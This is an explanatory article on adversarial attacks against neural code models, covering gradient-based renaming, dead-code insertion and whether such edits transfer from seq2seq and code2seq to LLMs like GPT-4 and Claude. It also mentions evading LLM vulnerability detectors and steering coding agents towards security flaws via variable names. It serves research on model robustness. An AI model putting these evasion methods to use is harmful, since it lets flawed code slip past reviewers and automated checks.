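# Do adversarial attacks on earlier neural code models such as code2seq and seq2seq also work on large language models?

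## What were the earlier code models, and what would it mean for their weaknesses to carry over?

Neural code models are neural networks that take source code as input and predict something about it, such as a suitable name for a function or whether the function contains a security flaw. Before large language models (LLMs) took over much of this work, researchers usually trained a separate, fairly small network for each task. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups found that they could change such a network's prediction with edits that didn't affect the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable. LLMs are far larger, and most of their users never train them for a specific task. Whether the old attacks still matter depends partly on how the small models worked and what "carry over" means.

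### What the small models took in and put out

A neural network can receive code in two main forms. One is a sequence of tokens, which are the program's words and symbols in order. The other comes from the syntax tree, which a compiler builds from the program's text. The tree's leaves hold names and values, and its inner nodes represent constructs such as loops and assignments. A path runs from one leaf up through the tree and down to another. In `a = b`, for example, a short path links `a` to `b` through an assignment node.

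*code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) used these paths to predict the name of a Java method from its body. Its network turns each path, along with the names at its two ends, into a list of numbers called a vector. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights learned in training, compares the result with every method name on a fixed list, and outputs the most probable name. *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) gives the example of a method that stores `a` in `temp`, copies `b` into `a` and then copies `temp` into `b`. code2vec names it `swap` with a probability of 95.47%, although that word doesn't appear in the body.

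code2vec can only output names that occurred in its training data. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *code2seq*, removed that limit. Their model samples 200 paths from a method, encodes each path node by node, and generates the name one word at a time, so that it can assemble `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` from five common words.

A plain seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) model reads a function as a sequence of tokens, without its syntax tree, and generates the function's name word by word. The design comes from machine translation. In the code2seq experiments, the best seq2seq model had 134 million parameters (numbers set during training) and an F1 score of 55.2 on the largest Java dataset, while code2seq scored 59.2 with 37 million parameters. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted.

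Most of the early attacks used code summarisation, which in this literature means predicting a function's name from its body. In another task, often called VarMisuse, researchers blank out one use of a variable and the model picks the missing variable from a handful of candidates. The usual models for this task are graph networks such as GGNN, which add extra links to the syntax tree and process the resulting graph, as *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) describes. In vulnerability detection, the model labels code as vulnerable or safe, and a wrong label can let a dangerous flaw through.

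The CodeBERT-class models, such as CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, fall between these networks and LLMs. They use the same network design as LLMs, the transformer, and have roughly 100 to 250 million parameters. Their developers pre-trained them on large amounts of code, and researchers then fine-tune them (train them further) for one task.

An LLM has billions of parameters and gets its task from a prompt, a written instruction that comes with the code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) separates general LLMs, such as the GPT and Claude series, from those trained mainly on code, such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. Many now run inside coding agents, programs that let an LLM edit files and run commands. Researchers testing an LLM also have to design the prompt. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang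 and colleagues (2023) wanted LLMs to do the same naming task as a small seq2seq model. The dataset had about 14,000 possible names, too many for GPT-3.5's input limit of 4,096 tokens, so they listed 500 names in the prompt, including the correct one, added a few solved examples and asked for a single word. They acknowledge that this made the task easier than the small model's.

### Edits that change the answer but not the program

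A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit to source code that doesn't change what the program does. Typical edits rename variables or add dead code, which never runs or has no effect on the result. Attacks on image classifiers can change pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but edits to code are visible, so *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) instead requires the edited program to behave like the original.

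Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, illustrate the idea with a three-line program:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

After two edits it looks like this:

```python
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

The variable `r` still ends up as 5, but in the illustration the predicted function name changes from `foo` to `delete`. (The model's input leaves out the real name.) The new last line prints a word on the screen, which strictly speaking changes what the program does, but Srikant and colleagues still count it as harmless, as do Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

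The edited version is an adversarial program, meaning that someone chose its semantics-preserving edits to make a model give a wrong answer. Another edit of the same kind, such as renaming `b` to `xyz`, might not change the model's answer, so an attacker needs a way to find the places and words that do. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses only the model's outputs.

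An attacker can also compute an adversarial program on one model, called the source model or surrogate, and try it on another, called the target model. If the program fools a target that played no part in computing it, the attack transfers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, compute edits with full access to CodeT5+, a small code model, and try them on two current systems, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose weights are not public. Such an attack is white-box on the source model and black-box on the target.

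The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs a model first answered correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. If an LLM names 600 functions correctly and gets 150 of those wrong once the code has changed, the ASR is 25%. Zhang and colleagues count whole function names, as in this example, while Srikant and colleagues count the separate words in each name. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) instead report robustness, which is 100% minus the ASR, so their 6% corresponds to an ASR of 94%. They also distinguish non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. Targeted rates are generally lower, and figures from different studies are rarely comparable without adjustment.

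### Three meanings of "carry over"

The statement that the small models' vulnerability carries over to LLMs can mean any of three things:

- (a) The same altered program fools both. An attacker computes it on the small model and gives it unchanged to the LLM, which then also answers wrongly.
- (b) The same attack method succeeds on both. The attacker runs it afresh on the LLM and finds edits that work there, possibly quite different ones.
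- (c) LLMs share the underlying weakness, a reliance on names and other surface cues in place of what the code does.

For an attacker, (a) is the most convenient, because it needs no access to the LLM beforehand and the small model takes little compute to run. To test it, it is not enough to fix the altered programs in advance, run the LLM on each program before and after the edits, and compute the ASR. The ASR counts only answers that were right before the edits. These can only stay right or become wrong, so anything that disturbs the model adds to the apparent success of the attack. For example, when Zhang and colleagues tested new prompts, meant as defences, on unaltered code, four commercial LLMs lost between 6% and 20% of the answers they had previously got right.

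Claim (a) therefore needs a random control. The experimenter makes the same kinds and number of edits, preferably in the same places, but picks the new names or inserted words at random. Suppose the transferred programs fool an LLM 25% of the time and the randomly edited ones 20% of the time. The computation on the small model then accounts for about five of those 25 percentage points, and the rest is general sensitivity to altered code. Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

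Several other studies do include random edits, among them two recent ones on LLMs. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) compares random and optimised text inserted into code comments. *NameTrap* (2026) examines whether variable names can steer coding agents towards security flaws.

| Study | Model and edit | Measure | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
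| Srikant and colleagues | seq2seq, up to five places edited | ASR per output word | 0% | 51.7% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | seq2seq, dead code added | F1 points lost | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Yefet and colleagues | code2vec, one variable renamed | Correct answers changed | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion* | LLM vulnerability detection, text added in a comment | ASR | 13.2% | 91.5% |
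| *NameTrap* | Six coding agents, identifiers renamed | ASR | 11.8% | 31.1% |

Chosen edits do better than random ones in every row, but the random figures vary a great deal. A control is still needed even though Srikant and colleagues found zero for random edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked the same type of model, and their randomly filled dead code did about half the damage of the optimised version. The very high random figure for code2vec is partly a result of the procedure. Yefet and colleagues allowed random renaming as many attempts per program as their own attack, which makes it closer to trial-and-error search than to a single random edit. A fair control for (a) has to match the number of attempts as well as the kind of edit.

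The random baseline on LLMs is well above zero. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, random renaming succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, depending on the model. In *NameTrap*, it reached 60% for one agent, Claude Code, on one category of flaw. Neutral names, which carry no particular meaning, averaged only 6.6% in the same study, so the type of random name evidently matters too. Without a control, a transfer rate of 20% or 30% doesn't show how much of the effect came from the source model.

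Claim (b) needs a different experiment, in which the attacker optimises against the LLM itself. This requires either the model's weights, which are available only for open models, or a large number of queries. The natural comparison is a random search with the same budget. Success would show that the old method can find weak points in the LLM, but these may not be the small model's weak points. Such an attack can also be impractical. When Wang and colleagues adapted an older query-based attack to Voyage-code-3, a closed model that ranks code for search engines, the attack needed about 10.8 million calls for 1,000 query-code pairs. Their own attack, computed on CodeT5+ and then transferred, needed 1,000 calls and had roughly five times the effect.

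Testing (c) doesn't require an attacker. One can remove or scramble the names and measure how much worse the model performs, preferably alongside edits that change the structure but keep the names. The code2vec paper reports a version of this test. Hiding the names and other leaf values cut the model's F1 from 58.4 to 12.3, while hiding the paths and keeping the values cut it only to 40.6. The paper lists dependence on variable names as a limitation and attributes it to training on popular open-source projects, where names are usually good. The equivalent evidence for an LLM is its drop in performance under random or neutral renaming, which is also the control for (a). A large drop strengthens (c) and leaves less of any transfer result for (a) to explain.

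Among small models, (b) could hold without (a). Yefet and colleagues ran their attack separately on two graph networks, and it changed about 42% of GGNN's correct answers and about 16% of GNN-FiLM's. Although both networks had learned from the same dataset, the researchers found no significant evidence that adversarial programs made for one network also fooled the other.

A single result can also reflect both (a) and (c). Wang and colleagues asked an LLM to pick the function that matched a description, where two of the wrong candidates contained names computed on CodeT5+. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on Python fell from 96% to 81%. When the researchers left out the gradients and mostly filled the names with words resembling the description, accuracy still fell to 87%. So about nine of the fifteen points lost required little more from CodeT5+ than a measure of which words are alike, and an attacker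 who assumed only (c) could probably have caused most of the drop.

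## How were the small models fooled?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error on known examples. The training software computes a gradient, which indicates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. In the early attacks on code models, the attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the input instead, to see which change to the program would raise the error most.

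With an image, the attacker can follow such a gradient directly by making some pixels slightly brighter. Names in a program are discrete, so the attacker can't shift `array` slightly along the gradient and get another name. The attacks published between 2019 and 2021 differ mainly in how they turn a gradient into a legal edit and how much of the edit they choose at random.

### Renaming one variable

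Yefet and colleagues' method, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), relies on the way code2vec stores names. The network has a fixed vocabulary and a table with one vector for each name in it. A one-hot vector can represent the choice of a name, with a 1 for the chosen name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the table gives the chosen name's vector. Most software looks up the row by its number instead, but a row number has no useful gradient. The one-hot vector's gradient contains a separate estimate for every name in the vocabulary.

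For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label y′ and computes

v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y′)

Here v is the one-hot vector of the variable's current name, θ is the network's weights, c is the program, and η is the step size. J is the error the network would have if y′ were the correct label, so subtracting its gradient moves the prediction towards y′. In a non-targeted attack, J is computed with the actual correct label, and the attacker adds the gradient to move the prediction away from it.

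Either way, v′ is no longer one-hot but holds a score for every name. The attacker takes the highest-scoring name, renames the variable throughout the function and runs the model on the result. If the prediction hasn't changed as intended, the attacker computes a new gradient from the new name and tries again. The gradient is only an estimate, so trying several high-scoring names at each step can help. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried two names per step and took at most two steps.

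The main example is a Java method that sorts an array by swapping neighbouring elements. The wrong labels were chosen arbitrarily, and the attack then searched for edits to the method that would make the model produce them.

| Edit to the sorting method | code2vec's prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sort` | 98.54% |
| `array` renamed to `ttypes` | `contains` | 99.97% |
| `array` renamed to `mstyleids` | `get` | 99.99% |
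| `array` renamed to `possiblematches` | `indexOf` | 86.99% |
| Unused variable `upperhexdigits` added | `escape` | 100% |

The loops, the comparison and the swap are the same in every version. Three of the four wrong answers also have a higher probability than the right one had, so a user couldn't detect the attack by looking for low confidence. The last row is a dead-code attack, in which the attacker declares an unused variable at the end of the method and optimises its name in the same way.

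Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on methods that code2vec had named correctly. In non-targeted attacks, renaming a variable changed 94% of the answers and adding dead code changed 78%. They suggest that renaming works better because a variable usually occurs in several places, while the dead code, an unused declaration, affects only a small part of the code.

The success rates of targeted attacks varied much more. Across ten labels drawn at random from the common ones, renaming succeeded about 39% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for `clear` to just under 90% for `mergeFrom`. The "up to 89%" in the paper's abstract is the figure for the easiest label. Inserting dead code succeeded 77% of the time for `mergeFrom` and less than 23% of the time for each of the other nine labels.

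A much simpler attack beat DAMP on four of the ten labels, including `run`, where it succeeded 59% of the time against DAMP's 48%. It counts how often each variable name occurs in training methods with a given label, divides by the name's total number of occurrences, and picks the names most specific to the label. This needs the training data but no gradients. The result suggests that DAMP partly exploits an association between names and labels in the training data. Another model trained on similar data could well have learned the same association, which is one reason to expect some transfer.

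The two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, were harder to fool. Their task was VarMisuse, in which the model predicts which variable belongs in a blank. Both read names character by character, so the attacker can rename a variable to any string. In one C# example, renaming the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method from the one with the blank made GGNN choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. The two candidates have the same type, so the program still compiles but contains a bug.

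Targeted attacks succeeded on 31% of GGNN's correct answers and 12% of GNN-FiLM's, compared with 42% and 16% for non-targeted attacks. Non-targeted attacks that changed characters at random, with the same number of attempts, succeeded about 4% of the time on either network. Yefet and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why code2vec did so much worse. It has fewer layers and far more parameters, and it chooses among about 200,000 names, while the graph networks choose among two to five variables. The tests didn't vary these differences separately, so they can't show which one matters.

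### Several edits in a row

DAMP makes one change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the attacker more kinds of edit and allowed a series of them. Their k-adversary applies k transformations and looks for the series that causes the largest error:

max L(q(x), y), over all series q of k transformations

Here x is the program, y is its correct name and L is the model's error. The eight available transformations rename local variables, parameters or object fields; replace `true` and `false` with equivalent comparisons; add a print statement, a branch that never runs or an error-handling try-catch block; or unroll one round of a loop.

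In most of these edits, the only free choice is a word, such as the variable's new name or the text to print. The attacker first applies the transformation, leaving a hole for each free word, to produce what Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a program sketch. The attacker then fills the holes with the words that, according to the gradient, should raise the error most. For a single edit, it is practical to try every type of transformation and keep the most damaging version. Five edits allow 8⁵, or 32,768, sequences of transformations, not counting the choice of where to apply them, so the method samples from the possibilities.

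Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested seq2seq and code2seq on function naming. On the smallest of the Java datasets, the F1 scores were:

| Gradient-chosen edits | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| One | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five | 11.5 | 15.5 |

One edit lowered each model's score by roughly two fifths. Five edits lowered seq2seq's score by 70% and code2seq's by 63%. The paths through the syntax tree evidently gave code2seq little protection. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues even report "surprising weaknesses" in code2seq that the simpler seq2seq doesn't have.

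The type of edit made a large difference. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) reports that, on the same dataset, renaming a variable lowered code2seq's F1 only from 41.4 to 38.9, while inserting a try-catch block lowered it to 33.6 and inserting a print statement lowered it to 31.2. On code2vec, renaming had been the stronger attack. Part of the difference is that many short methods have no local variable to rename, which was true of about 17,000 of the roughly 57,000 test methods. Inserted code may also do extra harm because code2seq samples a limited number of paths, and some of those then come from statements unrelated to the method's purpose.

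Renaming became more effective once researchers changed how they chose the new names. *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (2023) reports that successful attacks on code2vec and code2seq relied heavily on renaming. Even without renaming, the researchers could still change both models' predictions by altering a few statements that their analysis had linked to the predicted name.

### Choosing the places as well as the words

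In the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the gradient determines the words, but the places in the program are random. Srikant and colleagues treat both choices as one optimisation problem. A program P consists of n tokens, and the attacker has a vocabulary of possible new words. The site vector z has one entry for each position, equal to 1 if the attacker changes that position and 0 if not. For each position i, a one-hot vector uᵢ records which new word would go there. The altered program is

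P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

Wherever z is 0, the original token remains, and wherever z is 1, the new word replaces it. Possible insertion points count as positions too. The three-line program in the previous section, for instance, has five sites: its two variables and three places for a print statement. If the attacker renames a variable, z is 1 at each of its occurrences. The problem is then to

minimise ℓ(P′), with at most k sites changed and exactly one word chosen for each

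where ℓ is a loss that falls as the model's answer gets worse. The budget k limits how much of the program the attacker may touch.

With 12 sites, a budget of five and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 8 × 10²² ways to make five edits, which is too many to try them all. Gradient methods can search large spaces efficiently, but they work only on quantities that can change gradually, and the entries of z and u can only be 0 or 1.

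Srikant and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting each entry of z and u take any value between 0 and 1, with the entries of each uᵢ adding up to 1. A site that is 70% changed makes no sense as code, but the network can process it because a mixture of words corresponds to a mixture of their vectors. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step breaks a constraint, for example by exceeding the budget, the attacker moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. This method is called projected gradient descent. At the end, the attacker treats the values in z and u as probabilities and draws actual edits from them.

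The attacker can update z and u together, which Srikant and colleagues call joint optimisation. In their tests it tended to settle on a mediocre solution. Alternating optimisation first improves the choice of sites with the words fixed, then the words with the sites fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation as a round of joint optimisation, but three rounds were enough, compared with about ten for the joint version.

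Another difficulty is the shape of the loss. A small change in z or u can make it jump up or down, so the gradient at one point says little about what lies slightly further away. It is a bit like judging the slope of a hill from the side of a single stone. Srikant and colleagues replace the loss with its average over nearby points:

ℓ_smooth(z, u) = average of ℓ(z + μξ, u + μτ)

Here ξ and τ are random shifts, and μ, set to 0.01, keeps them small. They averaged over ten random samples to even out many of the jumps, so the gradient reflects the broader slope. Smoothing the choice of words, u, helped most, so they smoothed only that to save computation.

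One example is a Python function called `__call__`, with the parameters `a` and `ka`. The older method picked the loop variable `key` at random and renamed it to `save`, but the model still predicted `call`. When the attack optimised which variable to rename, it changed `a` to `copies`, which also failed. With smoothing, it renamed `a` to `datetime` instead, and the prediction changed to `create`.

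On the Python dataset, the attack success rates (ASR) against seq2seq were:

| Method | One site (k = 1) | Five sites (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint optimisation, smoothed | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating optimisation, smoothed | 30.25% | 51.68% |

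With one edit site, choosing the site raised the attack success rate by only about three percentage points, and smoothing added another seven to the alternating method. Adding more sites brought diminishing returns, and 20 sites raised the rate only to about 60%. On Java, the best method reached 29.08% with one site and 40.53% with five, while random edits again had a success rate of zero.

Because this ASR counts individual words, the share of functions with at least one wrong word is probably higher. Srikant and colleagues also attacked only functions whose full name the model had predicted correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. Ramakrishnan and colleagues computed F1 over all test functions, including many that the model already named wrongly.

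The attack works even on a seq2seq model that has learned little from variable names. Srikant and colleagues trained one with all variable and parameter names masked. Its F1 on unaltered code was only slightly lower, at 30.90 instead of 33.74, and the best attack did about as well as before, with an ASR of 31.43% at one site and 48.54% at five. The attacker can presumably exploit other tokens, such as field names or words in dead code. The best attack also worked without print statements, with an ASR of 26.46% at one site and 51.24% at five.

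### A simpler attack on code2seq

Srikant and colleagues put off testing their attack on code2seq, mainly because their software used PyTorch and the original code2seq used TensorFlow, a different framework. They expected the attack to work there too, because the attack changes tokens and code2seq performs about as well when trained on tokens alone.

Springer and colleagues showed that code2seq was vulnerable to new names, using a different method that needs no gradients. They looked at the length of each word's vector in the trained model. Rare words have short vectors, because training has hardly changed them from their random starting values. More common words have longer vectors, except for the most common, which occur everywhere and so reveal little about a method's purpose. Words with long vectors tend to influence the prediction most.

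code2seq splits a variable name into words and adds up the vectors of the first five. Springer and colleagues therefore pick a word with a long vector and repeat it five times to make one name. For the model trained on the largest Java dataset, renaming one randomly chosen variable in this way lowered F1 from 60.8 to 36.0. An attacker who can't see the vectors can pick frequent words from the training data instead, which lowered F1 to 38.8. A single word from the long-vector list, used once, lowered it only to 54.2. A name with the same word five times would look odd to any programmer reading the code, so this attack is less discreet than DAMP.

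### How much damage do random edits do?

The 0.00% in the seq2seq table, which suggests that random edits are harmless, is hard to reconcile with other results. It means that in thousands of functions, not one correctly predicted word changed, even after five random edits. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested random edits on seq2seq with the same Python dataset, F1 fell from 34.3 to 29.3 after one edit and to 25.2 after five.

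Differences in procedure explain some of this. The random adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues tries several transformations and keeps the most damaging one. Their test also includes functions that the model named only partly right, and these predictions may be less stable. Still, neither difference makes a rate of exactly zero likely. Optimisation does help attacks on seq2seq, since the better methods clearly beat the weaker ones, but the gap between 0% and 51.68% probably overstates how much.

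The results for code2seq are similar. When Springer and colleagues drew a word from the whole vocabulary and repeated it five times, the model trained on the largest dataset changed 77.3% of its predictions. Using words with long vectors raised this to 86.3%. Ordinary variable renaming changed 47% in an earlier study by Rabin and Alipour, which Springer and colleagues cite for comparison. These figures include predictions that were wrong to begin with, so they aren't attack success rates, but they show how little it took to change the model's predictions.

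### Did the attacks transfer between small models?

Yefet and colleagues were the first of these groups to test whether attacks transfer. An edit that worked in one program generally didn't work in another, but in a few cases the same dead code worked in several. For example, adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% probability both for a method that reverses an array and for one that searches for an element.

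Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence of the other form, transfer between models trained on the same dataset, such as the two graph networks. They left open whether adversarial examples transfer at all for code. The paper gives no rates for this check, so it can't rule out a modest effect. The finding also conflicts with the paper's reason for giving the attacker full access to a model, which is that an attacker without access could train an imitation of it and transfer the attack from there.

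Springer and colleagues trained code2seq on three Java datasets of different sizes, selected influential words from each model, and used each list to attack all three models. The table shows F1 on the same test methods, with one variable renamed to a word repeated five times.

| Model attacked | Unaltered code | Words from the whole vocabulary | Words from the small-data model | Words from the medium-data model | Words from the large-data model |
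|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-data | 36.9 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Medium-data | 56.4 | 49.2 | 35.9 | 34.9 | 43.3 |
| Large-data | 60.8 | 48.8 | 37.3 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

The whole-vocabulary column is a random control. Words from another model beat it in all six combinations, by 2 to 13 points. The small-data model's words worked almost as well on the large-data model as that model's own words. On the small-data model, random words did about three quarters as much damage as the large-data model's words. The attack transfers a list of influential words that is not optimised for any particular program. Springer and colleagues attribute this transfer to similar word frequencies across Java datasets.

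This may also explain why Yefet and colleagues found so little transfer between models. Their graph networks read names as characters, and a string like `scsqbhj` probably exploits a quirk of one network. Frequent words have similar associations in any large collection of Java code, so different models are more likely to respond to them in the same way.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, tested transfer between different architectures. Their models write a one-sentence comment describing a function, and the measure is BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human-written comment on a scale from 0 to 100. For each name in the program, their attack tries five replacements with related meanings and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It then applies the most promising two or three replacements. This requires only the source model's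 outputs. With at most two names changed, a small transformer scored as follows on the Java dataset:

| Code given to the transformer | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.58 |
| Random names | 27.38 |
| Altered to fool Rencos, which looks up similar code | 24.12 |
| Altered to fool a graph network | 21.59 |
| Altered to fool an LSTM (an older type of seq2seq network) | 19.10 |
| Altered to fool the transformer itself | 13.23 |

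The transformer scored about 25 points lower on programs altered to fool the LSTM, and 17 points lower on programs with random names, so roughly two thirds of the apparent transfer would have occurred without any source model. The comparison is imperfect, because only 31% of the randomly renamed programs still compiled. The attack can also rename the function, whose name is part of the input in this task and is often close to the answer.

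The results for Rencos show most clearly why a control is needed. Rencos combines a neural network with a search for similar functions in its training data, and the attack lowered its BLEU only from 44.0 to 40.68. The programs altered to fool Rencos lowered the transformer's score by 20 points, but random names alone lowered it by 17, so using Rencos to choose the changes added little.

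## Do programs altered to fool a seq2seq model also fool LLMs?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used an attack by Srikant and colleagues to alter programs to fool a small seq2seq model, then gave the altered programs to five LLMs. Every LLM misnamed some functions that it had named correctly before the edits. GPT-4, the most accurate of the five, lost 21% of its correct answers, and GPT-3.5 lost 29%.

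This is still the most direct test of claim (a), that the same altered program fools both the small model and the LLM. But when Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between small models, random names did about two thirds as much damage as the transferred ones. Some of the LLMs' answers might likewise have changed if the programs had been altered at random rather than to fool seq2seq.

### The experiment

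The seq2seq model had 48 million parameters and had learned to name Python functions, but it named only about 25% of them correctly. Srikant and colleagues had attacked roughly 2,800 functions that it named correctly, and Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random. They didn't use more because experiments with LLMs need a lot of computing power.

The smoothed version of the attack could change up to five sites in each function by renaming identifiers, replacing `true` or `false`, or inserting print statements and branches that never run.

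One of the functions sets up an object that sends messages over a network. Its body copies parameters such as `hostname`, `password` and `port` into the object. The attack added a print statement and several branches with a false condition, containing words such as `traverse`, `pspace` and `validity`. These words have no obvious connection to sending messages or to any other particular task.

The LLMs were supposed to pick a single word from the list of 500 names, but they sometimes replied with long sentences or went through the code line by line. Zhang and colleagues got better results by moving the instruction and the list to the system message, which developers train LLMs to follow more strictly. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM chooses words, to 0. At that setting, the model should always pick the most probable word.

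Four of the five LLMs were commercial models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude-Instant-1 and Claude-2 from Anthropic. All four were in the top five of a public ranking in November 2023. The fifth was CodeLlama-7B, a model from Meta with public weights and 7 billion parameters. All five are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current LLMs.

### What the LLMs got wrong

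Zhang and colleagues report percentages. The table also gives the numbers of functions these percentages are based on and 95% intervals, which account for chance in the choice of functions.

| Model | Correct before the edits | Wrong after the edits | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 670 | 141 | 21.04% | 18–24% |
| Claude-2 | 596 | 137 | 22.99% | 20–26% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 474 | 119 | 25.11% | 21–29% |
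| GPT-3.5 | 607 | 179 | 29.49% | 26–33% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 90 | 48 | 53.33% | 43–64% |

The ASR on seq2seq itself was 44.76%. This can't be a share of 1,000 whole functions, so it may count the separate words in each name, as Srikant and colleagues do. The LLM figures all correspond to whole functions, so the comparison between seq2seq and the LLMs is inexact.

GPT-3.5 was clearly easier to fool than GPT-4 or Claude-2. The differences among GPT-4, Claude-2 and Claude-Instant-1 are small enough to be due to chance. The CodeLlama figure is weak evidence because the model named only 90 functions correctly before the programs were altered. It also tended to write long explanations instead of a single word, and Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. They advise treating CodeLlama's results with caution.

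The edits lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy by less than the ASR. GPT-4 named 670 of the 1,000 functions correctly before the edits and still got 529 of those right afterwards. Its accuracy on the whole sample therefore fell by at most 14.1 percentage points. The drop was smaller if GPT-4 got some functions right only after the edits, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these there were.

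They conclude that an attacker can mislead very large LLMs by computing adversarial programs on a much smaller model. Others have repeated this without qualification, including *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024), which cites the finding that small models such as seq2seq are enough to produce attacks that transfer to large ones.

### How much did seq2seq contribute?

The experiment has no control with random edits, perhaps because Srikant and colleagues found that random edits had an attack success rate of zero. But when Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested seq2seq on the same Python dataset, five random edits did about half as much damage as five gradient-chosen ones.

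LLMs are also sensitive to random edits. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* reports success rates of 7% to 30% for random renaming. The ASRs of all four commercial models here fall within that range, although the task was different. *When Names Disappear* (2025), which used a task closer to naming, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy in summarising classes fell from 87.3% to 58.7% when the researchers removed the meaningful names.

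It is also unclear whether the LLMs failed on the same programs as seq2seq. More than half of the attacks on seq2seq failed, but the resulting programs stayed in the test and counted towards the LLMs' ASR. If GPT-4's errors were unrelated to seq2seq's, about 63 of its 141 errors would still be on programs that had fooled seq2seq, because those programs make up about 45% of the sample. A much higher number would be good evidence for (a). Zhang and colleagues could find the actual number without a new experiment, since they had both models' answers for every program.

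### Answers that change by themselves

The ASR counts only functions that the LLM named correctly in the original code, so it can be above zero even when the code hasn't been changed. Suppose an LLM chooses between a right and a wrong name for each of 100 functions, with equal probability. It will get about 50 right on the first run. If it is given exactly the same code again, it will get about 25 of those 50 wrong, an apparent ASR of 50%. About 25 of the other functions will change from wrong to right, but the ASR doesn't include them.

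Such near ties are likely in a naming task. If the list includes both `get` and `fetch`, an LLM's switch from one to the other counts as an error, even though either name might suit the function.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't completely prevent random switching, although in theory it should. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompt repeatedly at a very low temperature, the LLM always gave the same name for one piece of code, but its answers for another varied a great deal. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) also found that a temperature of 0 reduced the variation in ChatGPT's code without eliminating it.

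Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the problem on eight tasks unrelated to code. They gave five LLMs the same questions ten times at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 63% to 96% of the questions, depending on the task. It was least consistent on a task with ten possible answers, while the other tasks had two to four.

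These figures don't directly give a noise level for function naming. An answer has more chances to change over ten runs than over two. Atil and colleagues found that shorter replies were more stable, which should reduce the noise when the reply is a single word, but a list of 500 names offers many more alternatives than a multiple-choice question.

Zhang and colleagues tested two new prompts as defences. One added examples of altered functions with their correct names. The other asked the LLM to remove print statements and false branches before choosing a name. They also tried both prompts on unaltered code to check that the LLMs' answers didn't get worse, which provides a rough measure of noise. All percentages in the table are shares of the functions that the LLM had originally named correctly.

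| Model | Wrong on altered code, original prompt | Wrong on unaltered code, examples added | Wrong on unaltered code, removal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude-2 | 23.0% | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 25.1% | 9.5% | 20.3% |

For GPT-3.5, altering the code caused about four times as many errors as rewording the prompt, so the edits very probably had a real effect. For GPT-4, it caused about two and a half times as many. For Claude-2, the effect of rewording the prompt could account for most of the attack success rate.

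The Claude models' results with the added examples show how misleading an ASR can be by itself. Claude-Instant-1 made 46 errors on the altered functions and 45 on the originals. Claude-2 made fewer errors on the altered functions (65) than on the originals (80). The edits evidently did Claude-2 no harm overall, yet its ASR was 10.9%, which could be mistaken for a sign that the attack still partly worked.

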